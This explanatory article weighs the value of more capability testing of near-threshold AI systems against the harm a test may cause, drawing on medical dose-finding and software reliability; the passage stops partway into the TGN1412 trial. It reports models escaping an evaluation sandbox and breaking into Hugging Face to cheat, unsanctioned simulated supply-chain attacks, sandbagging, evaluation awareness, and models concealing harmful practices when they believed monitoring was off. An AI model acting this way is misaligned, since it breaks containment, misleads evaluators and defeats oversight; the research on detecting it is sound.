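# How intensively to test AI systems near a danger threshold: the value of information against the hazard of testing

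## The decision and a worked example

Developers of advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities. In these tests, called capability evaluations, researchers give a system tasks, such as finding flaws in software or planning a laboratory procedure, and record how far it gets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the abilities that need such tests, including cyberattack, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, AI research and unconstrained autonomy.

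The danger threshold is the level of capability or access at which an AI system could cause irreversible, large-scale harm. Nobody knows exactly where it lies. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a gate beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The threshold therefore depends on people and equipment as well as on the model. A model that leaves a novice far from being able to cause the harm may enable a well-equipped laboratory to do so.

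A near-threshold system is one that, on present evidence, may lie just below or just above the danger threshold. Astra, a model developed by OpenAI, was one example. In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. More tests followed, and within four weeks OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

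Testing settled the question there, but it can also do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the preliminary account that CSIS summarises, the models took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Astra was not involved. Because a test can cause this kind of harm, a developer near the threshold has to decide how intensively to test and when another test would do more harm than good.

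### Testing harder and scaling up

Test intensity is how hard evaluators probe a system. It includes the number of runs, the computing budget for each run, the tools and access the system gets, whether its safeguards are off, and whether it receives extra training for the test. All of these can affect the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluators may allow a model less computing power, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. A dangerous system can pass a test that is too gentle, so evaluators spend much of their time on elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

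Scaling means training a larger or more capable model, or giving an existing one much more computing power, access or autonomy. It changes what the system can do, whereas a harder test mainly adds to people's knowledge of a system they already have.

People often confuse testing a model with scaling it, which is understandable because training a bigger model also produces information. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes its large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. The distinction also blurs in the most intensive tests, since giving a model extra training and open access to tools scales it a little for as long as the test lasts.

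Still, a developer can do either without the other. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was over the threshold. The hold ended because OpenAI had set new security and safety requirements for the training environment, although no test had shown that the model was below the threshold.

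A developer in this position has four choices, all of which appear in that episode. It can test again, scale, hold at its present level without testing harder or scaling, or add safeguards as if the system had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI added such safeguards weeks before it knew whether Astra was Critical, when it isolated the model's test environments, restricted its network and tool access, and monitored all its work as an agent.

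### Value of information and hazard of testing

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a test result instead of before it. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularised the calculation in the 1960s, and health economists now use it routinely to decide which studies to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the expected value of perfect information, which is the value of removing all uncertainty, from the expected value of sample information, which is the value of a particular study. A study is worth doing if its expected value exceeds its cost.

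The value of information comes entirely from better decisions, so a test has zero value if the developer would do the same thing whatever it showed. Information gain, a more common idea, is how much a test reduces uncertainty, whether or not the result would change a decision. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses information gain to allocate effort in language-model evaluations.

On the other side of the ledger stands the hazard of testing: the probability that a test itself causes harm, multiplied by the size of that harm. The rule is then to test only while the value of information exceeds the hazard of testing. (Money and staff time count against a test too, but near the danger threshold they are the smaller worry.)

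Doctors have used this rule for decades because some of their tests injure patients. A colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 0.04% of patients, and 7.5% of perforations are fatal. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) defines the net benefit of a test as the value of its information minus its cost and harm, and recommends a test only if its net benefit is not negative. Testing is therefore worthwhile only for patients whose probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, a positive result is too likely to be a false alarm to justify treatment. Above the upper limit, the doctor should treat without testing first. The range between the limits is narrower for more harmful tests.

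Work on AI evaluation has mostly considered downsides of testing other than the harm a test could cause. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator may fairly require a test. They weigh its informational value against its burden, by which they mean intrusion into the developer's business and the resources the test consumes. They would start with tests that use few resources, such as multiple-choice questions, and move to realistic tasks with longer run times or tools if the early results are inconclusive or worrying. Their definition of burden leaves out harm caused by the test, so an evaluation could be proportionate in their sense and still fail the rule above.

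### One system, three tests

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is already above the danger threshold. Scaling it gains 10 if it is below the threshold and loses 100 if it is above, while holding it at its current scale gives 0. The units are arbitrary, and the loss of 100 is an average that could stand for a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 1,000 from a disaster.

Without a test, scaling has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the developer should hold. Scaling breaks even when the chance of being above the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

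The developer can now run a test that flags 90% of systems above the threshold and 5% of those below it. After a flag, the chance that the system is above the threshold rises to 82%, and the developer holds. After a pass, it drops to 2.6%, well under the break-even point, and the developer scales. This plan gains 10 in the 76% of cases where a safe system passes and loses 100 in the 2% where a dangerous one passes, for an expected value of 7.6 − 2 = 5.6. Without the test, the developer would hold and get 0, so the test is worth 5.6. A perfect test would be worth 8.

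After a pass, a second test of the same quality adds about 1.8 in value. Scaling at once is worth about 7.2, while retesting and scaling only if the system passes again is worth 9.0. A third test after two passes adds nothing, because the developer would scale whatever the result. Two passes lower the chance of danger to 0.28%, and a flag on the third test would raise it only to 4.7%, still below the 9.1% cutoff for scaling. Retesting after an initial flag also adds nothing, because a pass would leave the chance of danger at 32% and the developer would still hold.

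So far the example has assumed that tests are harmless. Now suppose each test causes a loss of 1,000 with probability *h*, but only if the system is above the threshold. The hazard of the first test is then 0.2 × *h* × 1,000, or 200*h*, and the test is worth running if that is less than 5.6.

| Test | Chance of being above the threshold beforehand | Value of information | Pays if *h* is under |
|---|---|---|---|
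| First | 20% | 5.6 | 2.8% |
| Second, after one pass | 2.6% | 1.8 | 7.1% |
| Third, after two passes | 0.28% | 0 | never pays |

The second test can be more dangerous than the first and still be worth running, because a pass on the first makes it less likely that the system is dangerous. Between the two tests, the value of information falls to about a third of what it was, but the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about an eighth of what it was.

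The limits that Böttcher and Felder describe for patients appear here too. A harmless test is worth running if the initial chance that the system is above the threshold is between 0.55% and 49%. With *h* at 2%, the range shrinks to between 0.71% and 24%. Nearly all of the reduction is at the upper end, so a hazardous test is hardest to justify on the systems most likely to be dangerous, which are the ones a developer would most like to know about.

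Two refinements change the figures slightly. The table judges each test by itself, but a first test also makes a second possible. A plan to test, and to retest after a pass, is worth 7.02 and carries a hazard of 220*h*, so it is worthwhile for any *h* under 3.2%. A developer who looked only one test ahead would stop slightly too soon. Safeguards, in contrast, make testing less valuable because they partly replace the information it provides. Suppose the developer could, at a cost of 3, scale with protections that cut the loss from 100 to 20. That option is worth 1 without any test, which lowers the value of the first test to 4.6 and the tolerable *h* to 2.3%.

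The answers also depend heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm from a test accident is 10,000 instead of 1,000, every limit on *h* in the table falls tenfold. Doctors can take their perforation rate from the records of many patients, but nobody has a comparable record for near-threshold AI systems or an agreed figure for the harm of an irreversible loss.

### What the numbers leave out

The second test's value of 1.8 depends on its errors being independent of the first test's. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption about medical tests but acknowledge that real results may be correlated. The assumption is less plausible for AI, because two evaluations that use the same tools, or fail to look for the same things, will tend to miss the same systems. If the second test catches only half of the dangerous systems that the first one missed, instead of 90%, its value drops from 1.8 to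 0.8, and the tolerable *h* drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. If it catches fewer than 19% of them, it has no value but is still hazardous.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes systems that detect an evaluation and sometimes underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The test in the example loses all its value if it flags fewer than 62% of dangerous systems, because a pass then no longer justifies scaling. A developer who believed the test flagged 90% of dangerous systems when it actually flagged 60% would scale after a pass and lose 0.4 on average, which is worse than holding without testing.

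How far this happens in practice is unsettled. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real use, and found that all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a right one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that a similar cue did matter for one of Anthropic's models. Fable 5.2 cheated on a trap task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line in the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line moved the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work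 on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Both studies concern conduct, not capability, so they do not provide figures to replace the 90% and the 5%, but they do suggest that tests can err in either direction. Misses are worse in the example, where ten more per hundred dangerous systems add 2 to the loss, compared with 0.8 for ten more false alarms per hundred safe systems.

The example also holds *h* fixed, but in reality it rises with test intensity. More runs, wider access and missing safeguards make a test more revealing, but they also give a dangerous system more opportunities to do harm. For example, a light test might flag 75% of dangerous systems with *h* at 0.2%, while a heavy test flags 90% with *h* at 2%. After subtracting the hazard, the light test is worth 2.2 and the heavy test 1.6, so the light test is the better choice even though it provides less information.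 If the heavy test's *h* were 1%, it would be worth 3.6 and would be the better choice. The decision therefore depends heavily on how steeply *h* rises with test intensity, which few people have tried to measure.

People have proposed six main approaches to this decision. Some would test as hard as possible, because they think the worst mistake is to pass a dangerous system after a weak test. Some would rank the available tests by the information each yields per unit of harm, and run them in that order. A more cautious method is to advance in steps, trying only settings in the safe set, meaning those that past results and stated assumptions certify as safe. Engineers often prefer a proof test, in which an object must survive a set load above normal use, because it shows a margin without finding the breaking point. Another approach is to predict where the danger lies from smaller models and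 easier tasks, without testing the near-threshold system itself. Finally, some would neither test harder nor scale further.

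## The case for testing as hard as possible

The case for hard testing starts from the fact that a model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with different prompts, different tools or a larger computing budget. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on the model's capability, and a weak test may put that bound far too low.

Users keep looking for ways to get more out of a model after evaluators have stopped testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that users can improve a model in unforeseeable ways by rewording prompts, training it further or connecting it to software. AISI's evaluators use the same methods, but they admit they are still far from being able to claim that they get as much out of a model as a well-motivated person could.

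A model can also become more capable without being changed, if someone improves its scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that breaks up its task, manages its tools and feeds results back to it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI systems wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a cheaper model. On tasks that involve working out what other people believe, GPT-5.4-mini did better with a scaffold than without one in all 72 runs. So a model that passes its tests may be more capable months later because someone has used a newer model to build a better scaffold for it.

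Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test each model both with and without its safeguards. Attackers can trick a model into ignoring its safety training, undo that training through a company's own fine-tuning service, or steal the model. Companies need the test without safeguards to learn how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed, because the other test shows only how well they hold.

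Evaluators would also rather discover unexpected behaviour in a test than after release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity evaluations, more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Language models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks harmed nothing real, and OpenAI had not yet released Astra to the public. At that stage a developer can still retrain a model, strengthen its safeguards or withhold it. After release, many people may already depend on the model, and if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can take them back. This argument depends on containment, which failed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

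### How much more a harder test finds

Elicitation can greatly change a test's result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

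More recent experiments vary one thing at a time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far more computing power than usual. They allowed each attempt between 5 and 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit answers repeatedly within an attempt. In half of the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right.

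The gains varied widely between benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, scores rose by 11.9 percentage points between the usual budget of 64,000 tokens and the new limit of 5 million. On FrontierMath they rose by 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, although the experiment used only 12 problems. Two software benchmarks and a medical one gained about a point or less. Letting models resubmit answers raised scores on every benchmark by 6 to 17 points. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably.

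The small software gains need careful interpretation, because how much more intensive testing finds depends on how intensive the earlier testing was. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the customary budgets, about 7 million tokens on one benchmark and 16 million on the other, by which point most of the improvement had already happened.

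In cybersecurity, customary token budgets have been too low to show what models can do. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models in its analysis, the horizon on short cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had used the lower limit to keep models comparable, and acknowledges that it understates their abilities. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no technical sophistication from the operator.

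These tests are fairly cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Evaluators also need many tasks and several attempts at each. *Early lessons* describes how AISI limits the expense by starting with quick automated tests and bringing in experts and longer tests if the results are worrying. However, if the first tests are too weak, they may miss a dangerous capability and the longer tests may never be run.

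Elicitation depends on the scaffold as well as on computing power. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions, with predictions registered in advance. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures halves the gap. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds, but this did not hold reliably, so evaluators cannot count on scaffolds mattering less as models improve.

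### How a gap in the tests delays the alarm

Low scores are a particular problem when a developer is waiting for evidence that a system has become dangerous. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how late that evidence may come.

The model puts danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10. The true level rises as AI improves, but nobody observes it directly. Evaluators have tests set at different levels on the scale, and a system can pass a test only if it is at least as dangerous as the test's level. Their estimate is the highest level at which a system has passed, so it can be too low but never too high.

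How much too low depends on the detection rate *r*(*y*), which measures how readily the tests around level *y* reveal a system that has reached it. The estimate stays at or below some level *ŷ* only if every test between *ŷ* and the true level *y*ₜ misses. The probability of that is

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ.

If the detection rate is a constant *k*, the estimate falls short of the truth by about 1/*k* on average.

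In one example, the danger threshold is 5, and danger rises by 1 each period until it reaches 10. Bova and colleagues compare a dense set of tests with a sparse one. Detection rates of 2 for the dense set and 0.5 for the sparse set reproduce their results. They then consider a case where evaluators lack the resources to write hard tests, so the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6.

| Tests | Average shortfall of the estimate when danger reaches 10 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected, in periods |
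|---|---|---|---|
| Dense throughout | 0.5 | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Sparse throughout | 2.0 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Dense up to 6, few above | 3.6 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Sparse up to 6, few above | 4.6 | 41% | 1.3 |

With dense tests up to level 6 and few beyond, the average estimate is only 6.4 when true danger has reached 10. Danger seems to the developer to have levelled off because there are few harder tests. The average delay in the last column can also mislead. For the sparse tests, it falls from 1.5 to 1.3 periods when the hard tests are removed, but only because many cases that were detected late are now missed entirely.

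Moving all the effort to hard tests does not solve this. If detection is poor up to level 6 and good only above it, the developer gets little warning as the system approaches the threshold and learns of the crossing about one period later than with the opposite arrangement. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers.

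AISI likewise built harder simulated computer networks after a model first solved one of its networks in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, solved the hardest network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Token limits cut off the longest tasks first, so they lower the detection rate at the top of the scale even if evaluators have written plenty of hard tests.

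The model gives less support to testing harder everywhere. Raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 2 removes 1.5 points of shortfall on average, but another fourfold increase removes less than 0.4. These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, but could not derive detection rates from them.

### What a clean record can prove

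Capability tests measure whether a system can do something at all. Developers also need to know how often a system does harm in ordinary use, and if the harm is rare, they may see many runs without it.

If a system fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate consistent with *n* runs without a failure at 95% confidence. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At AISI's average of $10 a run, that would cost $300,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

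The test runs may themselves cause the failure. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 runs will produce three failures on average, and at least one with 95% probability. A system ten times safer still has a 26% chance of failing at least once, and one a hundred times safer has a 3% chance. A crashed program is only a nuisance, but if the failure is irreversible, trial runs alone cannot show that it is rare unless the developer accepts a real chance of causing it. Simulation avoids the damage, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulation.

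Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. They examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, but this still needs far too much testing. The other is to run several programs written by separate teams and rely on them not to fail together, but at such low failure rates nobody can show by experiment that the programs fail independently.

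Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that past success is weak evidence about a period much longer than the record. Someone who starts with no view about a program's failure rate and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. On the same assumptions, the chance that it will run for another 10,000 is 1 in 11.

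Safety engineers look for other evidence instead. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains that assurance for safety-critical software consists largely of analysing documents such as requirements and specifications. Assessors do not expect to find faults at that stage, and finding one would cast serious doubt on how the developers had worked. A language model has no comparable design for assessors to analyse, because its abilities come from training. Analysis also has limits. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) points out that only testing can check whether engineers have understood the real world correctly.

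### Upper bounds and margins

Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that no evaluation of the present kind, however thorough, can set an upper bound on what a system can do. They see no principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything the system is capable of. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might succeed at the whole task if material in its prompt supplied what it lacked.

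They think this is less serious for misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities and can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages last only as long as nobody steals the model. With a system that acts on its own, evaluators can't measure themselves against a human attacker, because the system might use abilities that no person has managed to elicit.

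A developer can reply that it does not need an exact upper bound if it leaves a margin, treating a system as dangerous well before tests show that it is. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first safety frameworks from Anthropic and Google DeepMind included such buffers. The margin has to cover the difference between what the evaluators elicited and what anyone else might. On AISI's cyber tasks, a developer that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have needed a sevenfold margin just to allow for someone using 50 million. Harder testing lets a developer leave a smaller margin, which is probably the best practical argument for it.

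Barnett and Thiergart answer that buffers rely on milder warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability. Both could appear at once, for example if a single improvement in training produced them. This is a good objection to treating a buffer as a guarantee, but buffers are still useful because a developer that stops earlier will avoid some of the cases in which the tests fell short.

### Models that recognise a test

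All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but models are getting better at telling the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

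Models that can recognize a test may not act on that ability. The results of Hsu and Arnesen and of peralice conflict on this point, and *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, also gives mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. But in one episode a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to carry out a hazardous instruction, and carried it out. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing mentions of a possible test had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Reading a model's reasoning does not settle the question either, since Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always say when it is aware of a test.

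Even so, the possibility makes a clean record much weaker evidence of safety. If a model recognises 90% of runs as tests and never misbehaves in those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean runs are informative. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and to 1 in 100 if it recognises 99% of runs. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should narrow their safety claims wherever a model is known to behave differently in tests and in use.

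Sandbagging weakens capability tests in the same way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which secretly did badly on certain tests, and a second team had to find those two. After 160 hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. It then got permission to train the models, and after another 80 hours it had classified two correctly.

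The training was more useful than that score suggests. A single worked example of the right kind of answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still struggled to tell the two kinds apart. A developer near the danger threshold can accept that, because it needs to know what the model can do, whether or not the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to.

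Extra training may also help testers see how a model behaves when it believes it is unmonitored. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, tried 13 open-weight models and found none that reliably behaved well only when it suspected oversight, so they instructed some to do so. In one scenario, Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant for a company with practices that would put customers off. When told that monitoring was down, the model mostly suspected a trap and hid the practices from customers in only 11% of runs. This rose to 90% after the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the monitoring failure believable. The training made little difference when the model wasn't told that monitoring was down.

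Haroen and colleagues say that a model's restraint in a test of this kind is no evidence that it is safe. That is true if the model is certain to recognize the test, but otherwise restraint is weak evidence. Their results suggest that evaluators can strengthen this evidence by testing even more intensively. However, the training often damaged the models' reasoning, and the researchers had to add a further training step to limit this. Barnett and Thiergart point out a different limit. To restore a hidden capability, evaluators need correct examples to train the model on, and nobody can supply these for a kind of attack that no human has yet discovered.

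## Choosing tests by information gained per unit of harm

Two tests can be equally informative even though one is far more dangerous. A developer that can accept only limited risk therefore has to choose which tests to run as well as how many.

Ranking tests by information per unit of harm requires a measure of information. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty: −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is 0 bits for a known answer, 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 3.3 bits for ten equally likely possibilities. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it. Lindley was interested in experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than guide decisions.

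Suppose the danger threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, and a test causes harm if the threshold is at or below the level tested.

| Level tested | Chance of harm | Expected information gain (bits) | Gain per unit of harm | The same, with a fixed cost of 0.1 per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.72 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.88 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
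| 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The most informative test is at level 5, because either result rules out half of the possibilities, but it also has a 50% chance of causing harm. A test at level 8 is no more informative than one at level 2 but is four times as likely to cause harm.

Dividing the information gained by the harm favours the mildest test. With finer levels, the ratio would favour an even milder one, so a developer who followed it alone would raise the intensity in tiny steps. The last column adds a fixed cost for staff, computing and delay, equal to a tenth of one harmful event, which makes level 2 the best choice. If the harm is a catastrophe, however, any realistic fixed cost is negligible by comparison, and the mildest test is again the best choice.

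Most capability tests can be informative without causing harm, but the most informative ones tend to be near the danger threshold. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that a question reveals the most about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and almost nothing when the result is nearly certain. For a system near the threshold, the tasks it might either pass or fail include those just hard enough to be dangerous.

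### Penalised optimal design

Statisticians who plan drug trials have a method for this problem, called penalised optimal design. A design, ξ, specifies which doses to give and what share of the patients should get each. Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues (2011), in *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies*, write *M*(ξ) for the information the design yields per patient about the curve that relates dose to response, and Φ(ξ) for its average penalty per patient, which stands for harm and cost. If a trial can accept a total penalty of *C*, it can treat *C*/Φ(ξ) patients and collect *C* × *M*(ξ)/Φ(ξ) in information. The best design is therefore the one that maximises

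*M*(ξ) / Φ(ξ).

When the curve has several unknown parameters, *M*(ξ) is a matrix, and statisticians commonly maximise the determinant of the ratio.

The penalty is for the designer to choose. *Failure of Optimal Design Theory?* (2025) gives one that Dragalin and Fedorov developed for trials that track both benefit and toxicity. For a dose *x* it is

φ(*x*) = 1 / [*E*(*x*)ᵃ (1 − *T*(*x*))ᵇ],

where *E* is the chance that the drug works, *T* is the chance that it is toxic, and the constants *a* and *b* set how much each failure matters. If two doses work equally well but one harms half of the patients and the other a tenth, the more toxic dose has 1.8 times the penalty when *b* is 1 and 19 times when *b* is 5. Pronzato (2010), in *Penalized optimal designs for dose-finding*, showed that, for suitable penalties, giving cost enough weight forces the tests to cluster around the cheapest points.

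The ratio is the right guide only if the developer can use its whole harm budget on repeated tests that each add new information. In the worked example, a light test was worth 2.6 with a hazard of 0.4, and a heavy test with *h* at 1% was worth 5.6 with a hazard of 2. The light test has the better ratio, but the heavy test has the higher net value, 3.6 compared with 2.2. If the developer can run a second light test after the system passes the first, and the two tests' errors are independent, the pair has a net value of 5.5, which is higher than the heavy test's. The heavy test is still the better choice if the second light test would miss exactly the same systems as the first.

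Always giving the next patient the dose that currently seems best can also prevent a trial from finding the best dose, because giving nearly everyone the same dose yields little information about the others. Fedorov and colleagues simulated trials that followed this rule. Among those that started with three patients and aimed to find the most beneficial dose, 11.3% were stuck at the lowest or highest dose after 100 patients, and 10.9% were still stuck after 400. None of the penalised trials got stuck.

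The advantage was much smaller when the aim was to find the dose that produces a set level of response, which is closer to locating a danger threshold. With that aim, only 1.9% of the simple trials that started with two patients got stuck, and none of those that started with eight did.

### Dose escalation in cancer trials

Phase I cancer trials are usually the first tests of a new drug in people. They aim to find the maximum tolerated dose, the dose at which a set proportion of patients, such as one in three, has a severe reaction.

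The older method, 3+3, uses no statistical model. Doctors give three patients a dose and raise it for the next three if nobody reacts severely. If one patient does, they treat three more at the same dose and raise it only if none of those do. Otherwise they stop. At a dose that harms one patient in three, this rule leads to a higher dose 43% of the time. At a dose that harms only one in five, it stops 29% of the time, so it is often too cautious as well.

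The continual reassessment method updates a model of the dose–toxicity curve after each patient and gives the next patient the dose that seems closest to the target. If that dose is the median of the doctors' current beliefs about the target dose, each patient has an even chance of getting a dose above the target.

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed a rule that controls this chance directly, called escalation with overdose control. The next dose *x* is the one for which

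P(maximum tolerated dose < *x*, given the results so far) = α,

where α is a limit that the doctors set in advance, for example 25%. If they think the tolerated dose is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 600 units, the rule allows 195, whereas the median would be 330. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, show that the rule amounts to treating an overdose as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size, or three times as bad when α is 25%.

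Suppose a trial has 33 patients and the first gets a dose known to be safe. If the model is right, limiting each later patient's chance of an overdose to 25% means about 8 overdoses on average, while aiming at the median each time would mean about 16. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite simulations by Chu, Lin and Shih in which overdose control put fewer patients above the true tolerated dose than continual reassessment did, but took longer to find that dose. A hybrid that raised the limit, α, as the trial went on was faster and still protected patients better than continual reassessment.

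*Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) puts information-optimal designs and other dosing rules in the same framework. Each rule selects the next dose by minimizing expected loss, but for information-optimal designs the loss also depends on the information gained from earlier doses. Choosing between the rules therefore means deciding how much harm to current patients is acceptable for the benefit of later ones.

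Such trials narrow the estimate of the tolerated dose slowly, even with many patients. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe one at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia that started at 60 milligrams per square metre of body surface, capped the dose at 600, and raised α from 30% to 50%. After 33 patients, the 95% range for the tolerated dose was still 160 to 536, only about a quarter narrower than at the start.

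### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Two others received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

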